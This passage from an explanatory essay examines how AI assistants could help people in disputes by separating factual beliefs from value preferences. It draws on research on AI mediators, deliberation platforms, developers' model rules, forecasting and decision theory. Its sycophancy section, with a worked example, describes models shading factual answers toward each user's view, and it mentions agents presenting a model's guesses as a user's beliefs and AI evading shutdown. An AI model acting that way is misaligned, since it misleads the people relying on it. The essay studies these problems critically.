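A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), says the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information. It suggests that an assistant could talk to each participant before the group meets, first to help them learn about the topic and test their assumptions, and then to help them put their own view into words. This would come close to separating beliefs from preferences. The essay also suggests letting participants challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion and showing everyone the notes that win broad agreement. That would work for simple errors but be less useful for disputed facts, since the experts on the New York power lines could not have produced such a note about the health effects. The essay also warns that an assistant supplying facts could end up "cooking the books" against minority views.

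### Agents that speak for absent users

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write and vote for people, who have to do both themselves with the Habermas Machine. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion for the user, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. Users can correct anything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them.

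Low and colleagues compared opinions within the same discussion on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The pattern suggests that the agents' opinions came partly from the language model itself. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views.

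This matters for separating beliefs from preferences because notes about a user's values may not cover what the user believes about a new topic. Ben's agent might have notes that he loves the wetland but none on how likely he thinks an outbreak is. If it fills the gap with the model's estimate, the other agents will take that estimate for Ben's. A well-calibrated estimate from the model could even be an improvement, provided the agent labels it as the model's.

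Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. They used two language models to judge how well each statement represented the participants and how useful it would be to someone drafting a policy. No method did best on both, which supports the worry that statements can get wide agreement because they commit people to very little.

### A mediator that knows what each side wants

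*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) did measure preferences separately. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI system as the buyer. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues by how much each mattered to them. If there was a mediator, it could see both sides' point allocations.

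On average, sellers gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's review removed, 15.7 to keeping their own review up and 15.1 to receiving an apology. The buyer's points were 57 for a refund, 14 for keeping its review, 16 for removing the seller's and 13 for an apology. We can use these figures to compare two possible deals:

| Deal | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
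|---|---|---|
| Half refund, both reviews stay, no apologies | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologize | 86.0 | 45.4 |

The second deal is better for both, because each side gives up something the other values more. AI mediators proposed trades like this at 38% of their opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators, who were novices. The AI's advantage in total points seemed to grow with the scope for such trades, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056). About 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

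The points don't reflect whether the listing described the jersey correctly, which is the fact in dispute and affects what the parties will accept. In one failed dispute, the buyer refused to apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake. The scoring appears to count only the value of receiving an apology, but giving one is presumably harder for people who think they did nothing wrong. As with the Tribes' view of killing trout, the value of an outcome depends partly on what is true. A mediator that asked both sides how sure they were, or read the listing, might find that the apology was the real obstacle. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, a 2025 paper, lists "Information Conflict" separately from "Resource Conflict" as a cause of disputes, but it uses simulated parties.

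### Simulated stakeholders with a veto

Often only one side of a dispute is talking to the assistant. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models to take account of the others by imagining them. One of their examples is a researcher who asks whether it is all right to have AI write reviews of conference papers. The training method has four steps:

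1. A model lists people whom the user's action could affect and keeps the most relevant, here the papers' authors, the organizer who oversees the reviews, and the user's partner.
2. It writes a varied set of replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. It labels each reply as endorsing the user's action or pushing back, then simulates whether each stakeholder, including the user, would accept or veto that stance.
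4. It pairs replies that everyone accepts with replies that someone vetoes, and training makes the first kind more likely.

The model supplies all of these judgments itself, so nobody has to label the replies. The main results were large:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap between the model's endorsement rate and people's | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Users who say they intend to cause harm: model endorses the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
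| Conflicts where an online forum blamed the user: model sides with the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side in turn: model clears both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The ideal figure is zero in every row. A model could reach zero in the last two rows by blaming everyone, so the researchers also measured excessive criticism.

Stakeholders' factual beliefs enter only through the model's simulation of each stakeholder. Suppose Anna asks for help getting the wetland sprayed over Ben's objections. A simulated Ben would veto a reply that endorsed her plan, whether he doubted that an outbreak was coming or accepted her forecast and cared more about the wetland. The veto applies only to the reply's stance, so training on it would teach the assistant to push back, but not whether to discuss epidemiology or ecology.

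The simulation also starts from the user's account, which may be wrong about what other people believe or want. Doctors who had met patients with breast cancer greatly overestimated how many gave top priority to keeping their breast, so a model working from one paragraph could easily make similar mistakes. In the test with two narrators, each may be telling the truth but leaving out different facts. Judging both not at fault is inconsistent, but a model given only one account may have no way to detect that. It would do better to ask the user what the other person would say happened.

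### Trade-offs as settings

Another approach is to let users choose how much each quality of an answer matters. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied a method that trains a model to maximize a weighted sum of two scores:

$$w\,r_{\text{helpful}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

The second score might measure correctness, brevity or truthfulness. Each value of $w$ gives a different model, and users pick the one with the balance they prefer. A developer can avoid training a model for every setting by using the nearest trained model or blending two, but neither method reliably matched a model trained for the exact setting.

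A setting that lets users weight one quality of an answer against another is useful only if the two conflict. In a dataset with human ratings, the more helpful of two answers was also the more correct one in 97.3% of the pairs that the researchers could compare on both. Training improved both scores at every weight they tried, so there was little reason to make users choose. The briefer answer was the less helpful one 77.4% of the time, and the setting did produce a trade-off between helpfulness and brevity.

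The results were worse with ratings from GPT-4. Models trained for helpfulness and truthfulness scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model at every weight. Much of the drop was probably an artifact of the models having become long-winded and repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, both scores rose.

A truthfulness setting would do little for people who disagree about facts. Anna and Ben both want a true answer about the outbreak, and a lower weight on truth would help neither of them. The weights don't include their factual beliefs. The model is instead affected by the beliefs of the raters, who decided which answers were correct and may have scored answers highly for correctness that only seemed helpful.

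People also mean different things by truthfulness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. These preferences partly reflect beliefs about where to find the truth, so two people who chose the same setting could still expect different answers.

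### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write general rules for these situations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is called a constitution, and the version discussed here dates from January 2026. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, including to generate training data.

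Both documents call for honesty on factual questions. The Spec says models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists honesty, thoughtfulness and care for the world as qualities Claude should combine with being very helpful.

The Spec also has a rule, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that comes close to separating beliefs from preferences. Under this rule, a model should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", or a chance to think. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism, and it should not treat its guess about what the user will choose as a choice the user has made. For Anna, that means telling her about new evidence on the virus and then letting her decide, much as a good decision aid does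 for a patient.

On contested values, Anthropic's text emphasizes fairness between political sides. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* says Anthropic wants people "across the political spectrum" to rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a similar hope that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude's conduct sensible.

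Even-handedness is a good rule for values, but many political disputes are partly about facts. RAND's two camps of gun policy experts expected stand-your-ground laws to change firearm homicides by equal amounts in opposite directions. An assistant that averaged the two predictions would report no effect, contrary to the rigorous studies RAND reviewed. An assistant therefore has to decide which parts of a question are factual before it can be fair about the rest, and people whose beliefs the evidence contradicts may consider even an accurate answer biased.

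Under both documents, an assistant should also consider other people's interests when they conflict with a user's wishes. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful to society as well as to its users, and OpenAI's value of care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. These values are too general to determine how much of Anna's goal an assistant should sacrifice for Ben's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases.

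Written rules are goals that a model may not yet meet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is the most direct threat to separating beliefs from preferences honestly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe two kinds in their review of earlier research. In factual sycophancy, which several studies since 2023 have documented, a model agrees with a user's false claim or gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In social sycophancy, a model approves of the user's actions or point of view when there is no established correct answer to check against.

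Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which social sycophancy made users more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users nevertheless rated sycophantic models as better and trusted them more, so training on preference labels can reinforce sycophancy. Telling users that a model was sycophantic changed their opinion of the model but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

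A little factual sycophancy would be enough to keep Anna and Ben disagreeing about whether to spray. Suppose the evidence supports an outbreak probability of 0.18. With their loss ratios of 5 and 4, neither should spray, so an honest assistant could end their dispute if both accepted its estimate. But if the assistant talks to each of them separately and moves its answer halfway toward what that person already thinks, it tells Anna 0.24 and Ben 0.14.

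| Estimate each person accepts | Anna's product | Ben's product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.18 for both | 0.90 | 0.72 | Neither sprays |
| Sycophantic: 0.24 for Anna, 0.14 for Ben | 1.20 | 0.56 | Only Anna sprays |

The assistant would also misdiagnose the dispute. If it ran the swap test on the new probabilities, Anna would decide against spraying using Ben's figure (0.14 × 5 = 0.70), but Ben would still refuse using Anna's (0.24 × 4 = 0.96). The assistant would conclude that the dispute was partly about values, when an honest forecast alone would have settled it.

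Developers can train against factual sycophancy by rewarding correct answers, but this is harder for forecasts. Nobody knows whether an outbreak is coming when Anna asks, and one season's outcome isn't enough to tell whether 0.18 or 0.24 was the better estimate. Neither Anna nor Ben would notice the sycophancy, because each would hear a plausible number close to their own.

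## Where the separation failed and what an assistant could do about it

A sycophantic assistant would shift its forecasts towards what Anna and Ben already think, but people can do that without any help.

### Beliefs that follow interests

At Glen Canyon, the agency that sells hydropower chose the probabilities that suited its business, and RAND's gun policy experts rarely expected a law they liked to do any harm. Neither case proves that interests shaped beliefs, because nobody assigned the interests at random. Experimenters can get closer to proof by varying whether the evidence favors a person's side.

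The best-known experiment of this kind is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Participants read a table of results from an invented study of either a skin cream or gun control and said what it showed. The table was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Someone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the data favor gun control.

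People who were good with numbers did better than others when the right answer was about skin cream or suited their politics, but not when it went against their politics. Many readers concluded that clever people use their skill to defend their side. If so, better explanations might only deepen a dispute.

That conclusion has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that one independent team replicated the result, six failed to, and three had mixed results. Kahan objected in an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) that one of the failures used a different design and a sample with a different range of numeracy and ideology. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study, after one of the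 original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable.

They found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, or 8.1 points after allowing for what they already believed about the topic. But skill with numbers helped equally whichever side the answer favored. On gun control alone, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which tested 1,114 people on questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

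Politics probably distorts how people read evidence, though only moderately and not on every topic. An assistant that does the division for its users should help both sides. But in these experiments the correct answer was printed on the page, and nobody's livelihood depended on it. The distortion could be larger when a utility's expert or a campaigner has to estimate something that isn't in any table.

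### How good are models' forecasts?

An assistant could avoid the problem by taking the probability from a source with no stake in the dispute, such as a language model. The best models now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions about current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of model still matters, because a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

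The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, although it had to extrapolate from human forecasts last collected in 2024. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. There is no prediction market on mosquito-borne outbreaks in Anna and Ben's town, so a model would have to forecast them without a market price.

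Many disputes are about what a policy would do, which is harder to check than whether an event will happen. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans for economic studies and compared the models' forecasts with results released after their training data ended. The newest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the outcome among people.

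| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

The model's squared error was therefore about half that of someone who always predicted no effect. The models' 80% ranges contained the result roughly 80% of the time and were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. An assistant could tell the parties how uncertain each prediction is. However, a few papers accounted for much of the error, and nearly all the studies were randomized trials with detailed plans to give the model, whereas a town deciding about a wetland has no such plan.

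Asking a model to imitate the people in a study seems to work less well than asking it for the result. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) trained models on pilot data from two trials that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. The models reproduced the vaccination rate in each group, but not how the interventions changed behavior. An assistant that simulates Ben to predict his reaction to a policy could make the same mistake.

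Models also do worse on topics people disagree about. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments. The models were 78% accurate, but had trouble with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to give the direction of effects published in leading economics and finance journals. Commercial models were right 74.5% of the time on ordinary findings and 60.8% of the time on findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers.

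Lee and colleagues also argue that the models lean towards intervention. Commercial models were right 72.5% of the time when the published result matched what supporters of intervention would expect, and 64.1% when it matched the market view. However, 57.7% of the published results favored the intervention side. A model that guessed at random in those proportions would be right on 57.7% of the first group and 42.3% of the second, a bigger gap than the models showed. The models' answers favored intervention 59.5% of the time, only about two points more often than the published results did. Matching the questions for difficulty, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't remove the effect of this imbalance.

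A model's forecast is thus a reasonable starting point, and probably a better one than an estimate from anyone with a stake. The assistant should ask for it in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention who wants to know, because sycophancy could otherwise tilt the forecast towards that person's interests. It should also ask models from different developers, since the two Claude models that Lee and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards the market view.

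### Factual findings that carry values

Even an expert with no stake in the outcome may have to make value judgments to reach a factual conclusion, such as where to set the cutoff for statistical significance in the power line dispute.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic version of what is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves an ethical judgment.

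Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept any hypotheses themselves. This is the division of labor that decision analysts want. He pointed out that a given probability that a vaccine contains no live polio virus could be high enough for pet monkeys but too low for children. Since a scientist can't know every use of a finding, no single threshold for accepting it could be right.

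Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.30 is accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.30, and must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Douglas agrees in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an estimate of uncertainty only moves the value judgment back a level.

In a single decision, though, uncertainty about a probability need not cause trouble. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of an outbreak is either 0.10 or 0.40 and can't say which is likelier. With Anna's loss ratio of 5, the expected loss from doing nothing is

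$$\tfrac12(0.10\times5)+\tfrac12(0.40\times5)=0.25\times5=1.25$$

so the adviser can simply report 0.25. How much work to put into improving that estimate does depend on the stakes, but the estimate itself needn't.

Douglas's better objection is that values enter long before anyone calculates a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats three doses of dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s found less cancer, which led Maine to weaken its water standards.

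Jeffrey's advice can be extended to the slides. If 10 of 50 slides clearly show cancer and another 10 each have a 50% chance of being cancerous, a pathologist who counts only the clear cases reports a rate of 20%, and one who also counts the uncertain cases reports 40%. A third, who gives a probability for each slide, reports an expected 15 cancers, or 30%, and leaves regulators to decide how cautious to be. This works if the doubt is about what is happening in the tissue. If pathologists disagree about what the word "cancer" should cover, probabilities won't settle it, and they have to choose a definition that suits the purpose.

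A real study also involves too many such choices to give each one a probability. Douglas's example is the death certificates epidemiologists use, whose error rates for rare diseases are not well known. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, adds that a finding with every qualification attached may be too vague to guide anyone, and that deciding how much to hedge is another value judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, report that most philosophers who work on the question now reject the ideal of value-free science, though several have recently tried to revive some form of it.

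The split can still be useful, because an assistant can check whether the hidden value judgment is large enough to affect the choice. With their original loss ratios, Anna would spray above a probability of 0.20 and Ben above 0.25. If two ways of counting past outbreaks give 0.10 and 0.15, the choice between them may well involve values, but neither person would spray in either case. If they give 0.18 and 0.28, choosing the method in effect decides whether to spray, and the assistant should tell Anna and Ben. Models can rerun an analysis under many sets of assumptions much faster than people can. Vivalt's results suggest that models can also report the resulting uncertainty fairly well, but not that they would notice a value judgment hidden in someone else's data.

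### Values that resist trade-offs

The Zuni and Hopi objections to killing trout did not fit into a weighted sum, and neither did some MS patients' refusal to accept any risk of PML. Psychologists use the terms "protected value" and "sacred value" for a value that its holder refuses to trade against others.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, who introduced the term "protected values" in 1997, found that people who hold them tend to judge a small violation about as wrong as a large one. Swing weighting fails in such cases because it depends on how much an objective changes. Merely asking for a trade-off can also do damage. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the child. Jeremy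 Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Adding money to a deal made people with sacred values angrier, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side made them less angry. An assistant that asked the Zuni how many dollars a trout's life was worth could therefore make a settlement harder to reach.

But these values are often less absolute than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people would compromise on them when the harm was small or unlikely, or after trying to think of exceptions. The Tribes' view of killing trout included an exception for deaths that sustain other life.

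The obvious remedy is to treat a protected value as a constraint. The assistant first removes every option that violates it and then finds the best of the rest. It can also report how much lower the best remaining option scores than the best option overall. At Glen Canyon, a rule against killing trout that crews could move alive would have lowered the average score from 0.606 to 0.603. Nobody would have to decide how much a life is worth, and people who put no weight on the trout might accept such a small loss.

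Constraints can also make people give up a large benefit to avoid a small risk. A patient without JC virus antibodies who refuses any risk of PML avoids a risk of at most 0.09 in 1,000, but she gives up a drug that spared about 260 patients in 1,000 a relapse over two years. She may still refuse, but an assistant should make sure she has seen both numbers.

An absolute constraint can rule out every option. Every plan at Glen Canyon, including no action, involved killing some trout in the tributary, so a total ban on killing would have left nothing to choose. A ban on any risk of death causes the same problem, because almost every option carries some risk. The assistant could instead set a limit, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of violating the value, but the risk accumulates across decisions. Over 100 independent decisions at that limit, the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.999^{100}$,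 or about 10%. Choosing the limit also reintroduces a trade-off, though perhaps in a form the person finds easier to discuss.

The psychological research is about how people answer surveys and react to stories, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to an assistant that worked this way. Such an assistant would also give people a reason to exaggerate, since anyone who declared a value sacred would get a veto.

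### Answers meant to steer the result

People who know how their answers will be used may deliberately answer dishonestly. The usual way to get honest probabilities is a scoring rule, which pays forecasters more the closer their forecast is to what happens. This can fail when the forecaster also cares about the decision based on the forecast.

Suppose the town will spray if an ecologist, Fiona, puts the chance of an outbreak above 0.20. She truly thinks it is 0.30, but she loves the wetland. The town pays her 100 dollars minus a penalty for error. If she reports $q$, and $x$ is 1 if there is an outbreak and 0 if not, her payment is

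$$100\,\big(1-(x-q)^2\big)$$

If her real probability is $p$, her expected payment is

$$100\,\big(1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2\big)$$

This is highest when $q=p$, so she would be honest if she had no other interest. Reporting 0.30 earns her 79 dollars on average and reporting 0.20 earns her 78. The lie costs her one dollar and keeps the wetland from being sprayed. If that is worth 500 dollars to her, the town would have to multiply the payments by more than 500 to keep her honest.

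So far we have assumed that the town can find out whether an outbreak would have happened without spraying, perhaps from a similar wetland nearby that nobody sprays. Without such a wetland, the town can check Fiona's forecast only if it doesn't spray. If she honestly reports 0.30, the town sprays and she earns nothing, but if she reports 0.20, it doesn't spray and she earns 78 dollars on average. The scoring rule therefore gives even a forecaster who doesn't care about the wetland a reason to lie.

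The computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues worked out a fix for this second problem. The town has to leave some chance of every action whatever the forecast, and pay more for a forecast when the action that makes it checkable was unlikely. Suppose the town follows its rule 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. If Fiona honestly reports 0.30, it leaves the wetland alone only 5% of the time but then pays her 20 times the usual amount, so she again expects 79 dollars. If she reports 0.20, it leaves the wetland alone 95% of the time and divides the payment by 0.95, so she expects 78 dollars, one less than for the honest report. However, the town must do what it thinks is wrong one time in 20, which few towns would accept in an epidemic. Fiona's love of the wetland could also still lead her to report 0.20.

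Another solution is to give the forecaster a share in how well the decision turns out. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed that rules that reward both honest recommendations and honest forecasts in effect do this. It works if the share outweighs any private interest, which again could be expensive. It is usually simpler to ask someone with no private interest, or to use the median of several forecasts so that one extreme answer can't move the result far.

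Utilities are harder to protect from exaggeration, because no later event reveals whether Ben's loss ratio was really 2. Economists have a method that charges each person for the loss their answer imposes on everyone else. If Ben's answer changes the decision and costs the others 300 dollars, he pays 300 dollars, so he gains by exaggerating only if the change is worth more than that to him. But the method favors people with money to spare, and it would be offensive to charge a Tribe for protecting a sacred site.

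An easier option is for the assistant to recalculate the recommendation leaving out each person's answers in turn, or to work out how far each answer would have to move to change the result, as in the break-even calculation for Glen Canyon. If one person's answer decides the result, the assistant should look for independent evidence on that answer before relying on it. This would not catch several people who slant their answers in the same direction.

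### When more facts prolong a dispute

Honest people with good evidence may still not move closer to agreement. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that research often prolongs political conflict because the science is done well. Nature is complicated enough that each side can find true facts to support its position. Different disciplines also study different parts of a problem, and their approaches tend to go with different values. Apparent uncertainty may then be a mismatch between several bodies of sound research, and more research can add to it.

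Sarewitz's main illustration is the 2000 presidential election in Florida. The question was only which candidate had more votes. The certified margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, but machines had failed to record a valid choice on more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on what counted as a valid vote. Sarewitz expects that if statisticians, psychologists and engineers had been given the problem, they would have argued about methods while everyone else examined their politics. The courts settled the election in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the rules. Sarewitz concludes that a society has to settle the values in a dispute politically before science can help.

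Florida is an unusual example, though, because the margin was less than a hundredth of one percent, close enough for the choice of counting rule to matter. In a landslide, every reasonable rule would have produced the same winner, and the experts' disagreements would have been harmless.

New evidence can narrow some disputes about risk without anyone settling their values first. The antibody test for natalizumab brought patients and neurologists closer together because it gave them information about a probability that both groups cared about. By contrast, as Sarewitz points out, people can treat climate change as a problem of energy, biodiversity, farming or economic development, and each view calls for different research. The gun debate is somewhere in between, because research has strengthened the evidence on some laws without persuading every advocate.

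Reasonable people can also end up further apart after learning a fact if they disagree about what it means. Blake and Yael, the pair from the AI risk study, gave figures that imply they would disagree more if evaluators found that AI could evade shutdown.

Before it searches for evidence, an assistant should ask each side what result would change its choice. If a farmer objects to the forced sale of land, another study of electric fields won't address that objection. If both sides can name such a result, the assistant should get them to agree on the measurement in advance and then show them the same evidence. An assistant that searches separately for each user could easily give both of them accurate studies that support opposite conclusions, as Sarewitz describes. Asking what would change people's minds has had disappointing results so far, both in the AI risk study and in the tests of whether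 models can name their own cruxes.

### Models that do the whole calculation

Some systems already try to separate beliefs from preferences and then combine them. The best known is DeLLMa, which Ollie Liu, Deqing Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each decision, a language model lists the unknown factors, such as next year's weather and crop prices, and estimates how likely each factor's possible values are. The system then samples possible futures and has the model rank combinations of an action and a future. It fits a utility function to these rankings and recommends the action with the highest average utility.

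Liu, Fu and colleagues tested it on which fruit a farmer should plant and which stock an investor should buy, and it improved accuracy by up to 40% over simpler ways of prompting the model. In both tasks the aim was to make as much money as possible, so there was a right answer and nobody's values were in doubt. The same model supplied both the probabilities and the rankings, so if it is biased in favour of apricots, it could overestimate the chance of a good apricot harvest and also rank apricots too highly. For Anna and Ben, the system would need to replace the model's rankings with theirs.

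Other researchers have worked on the preference half of the problem. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had language models interview people about what they wanted, then predict their answers to new cases. In tests on topics such as which articles a person would like to read, the interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and took no more effort. A later system, OPEN, uses a language model to propose what might matter to a person and a statistical method to choose the most informative question. Both systems served one user at a time and learned what that user would choose. Like preference labels, a person's choices can reflect mistaken beliefs as well as tastes.

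An assistant for people in dispute would need to combine forecasts from a source with no stake in the dispute, an interview with each person about their values, and an explicit calculation that either side could check. Each part has some evidence behind it, but the tests described here don't show how well the combination works when people disagree about both the facts and the values, and know that their answers will affect the outcome.

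### The cases compared

The table lists who supplied each half of the split in the main cases, and what came of it.

| Case | Who supplied beliefs | Who supplied values | Did the split hold? | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver police bullets | Ballistics experts | Policy makers chose the goals, analysts set equal weights | Yes, in an easy case | Yes, the police adopted the new bullet |
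| New York power lines | Two critics, with comments from pro-line experts | Nobody | Only in the wording of the claims | No |
| Glen Canyon trout | A scientific panel and the parties | Eight agencies and Tribes | Mostly, but not for the Tribes' views on killing | Partly, since the Bureau chose the runner-up, live removal |
| RAND gun surveys | Gun policy experts | The same experts, through their ratings of laws | Doubtful | No decision was at stake |
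| Natalizumab model | Trials and reports of PML | Two patient representatives | Yes, but with implausible weights | No, the decisions came first |
| Patient decision aids | Medical studies | Each patient | Partly, since wording can change the answers | Yes, in some trials |
| The duel | The two duelists | The two duelists | For each man, but not for the pair | Hypothetical: averaging forbids a duel both want |
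| Preference labels | Raters, without being asked | The same raters | No | The labels train the model either way |
| AI risk forecasts | 22 forecasters | Nobody | Not tested | No decision was at stake |
| Habermas Machine | Participants, in the same paragraph as their values | Participants | Not attempted | It changed opinions, but no policy depended on them |
| Jersey dispute | Nobody | Buyer and seller, by dividing points | For values only | It led to more offers of trades, but not clearly to more settlements |
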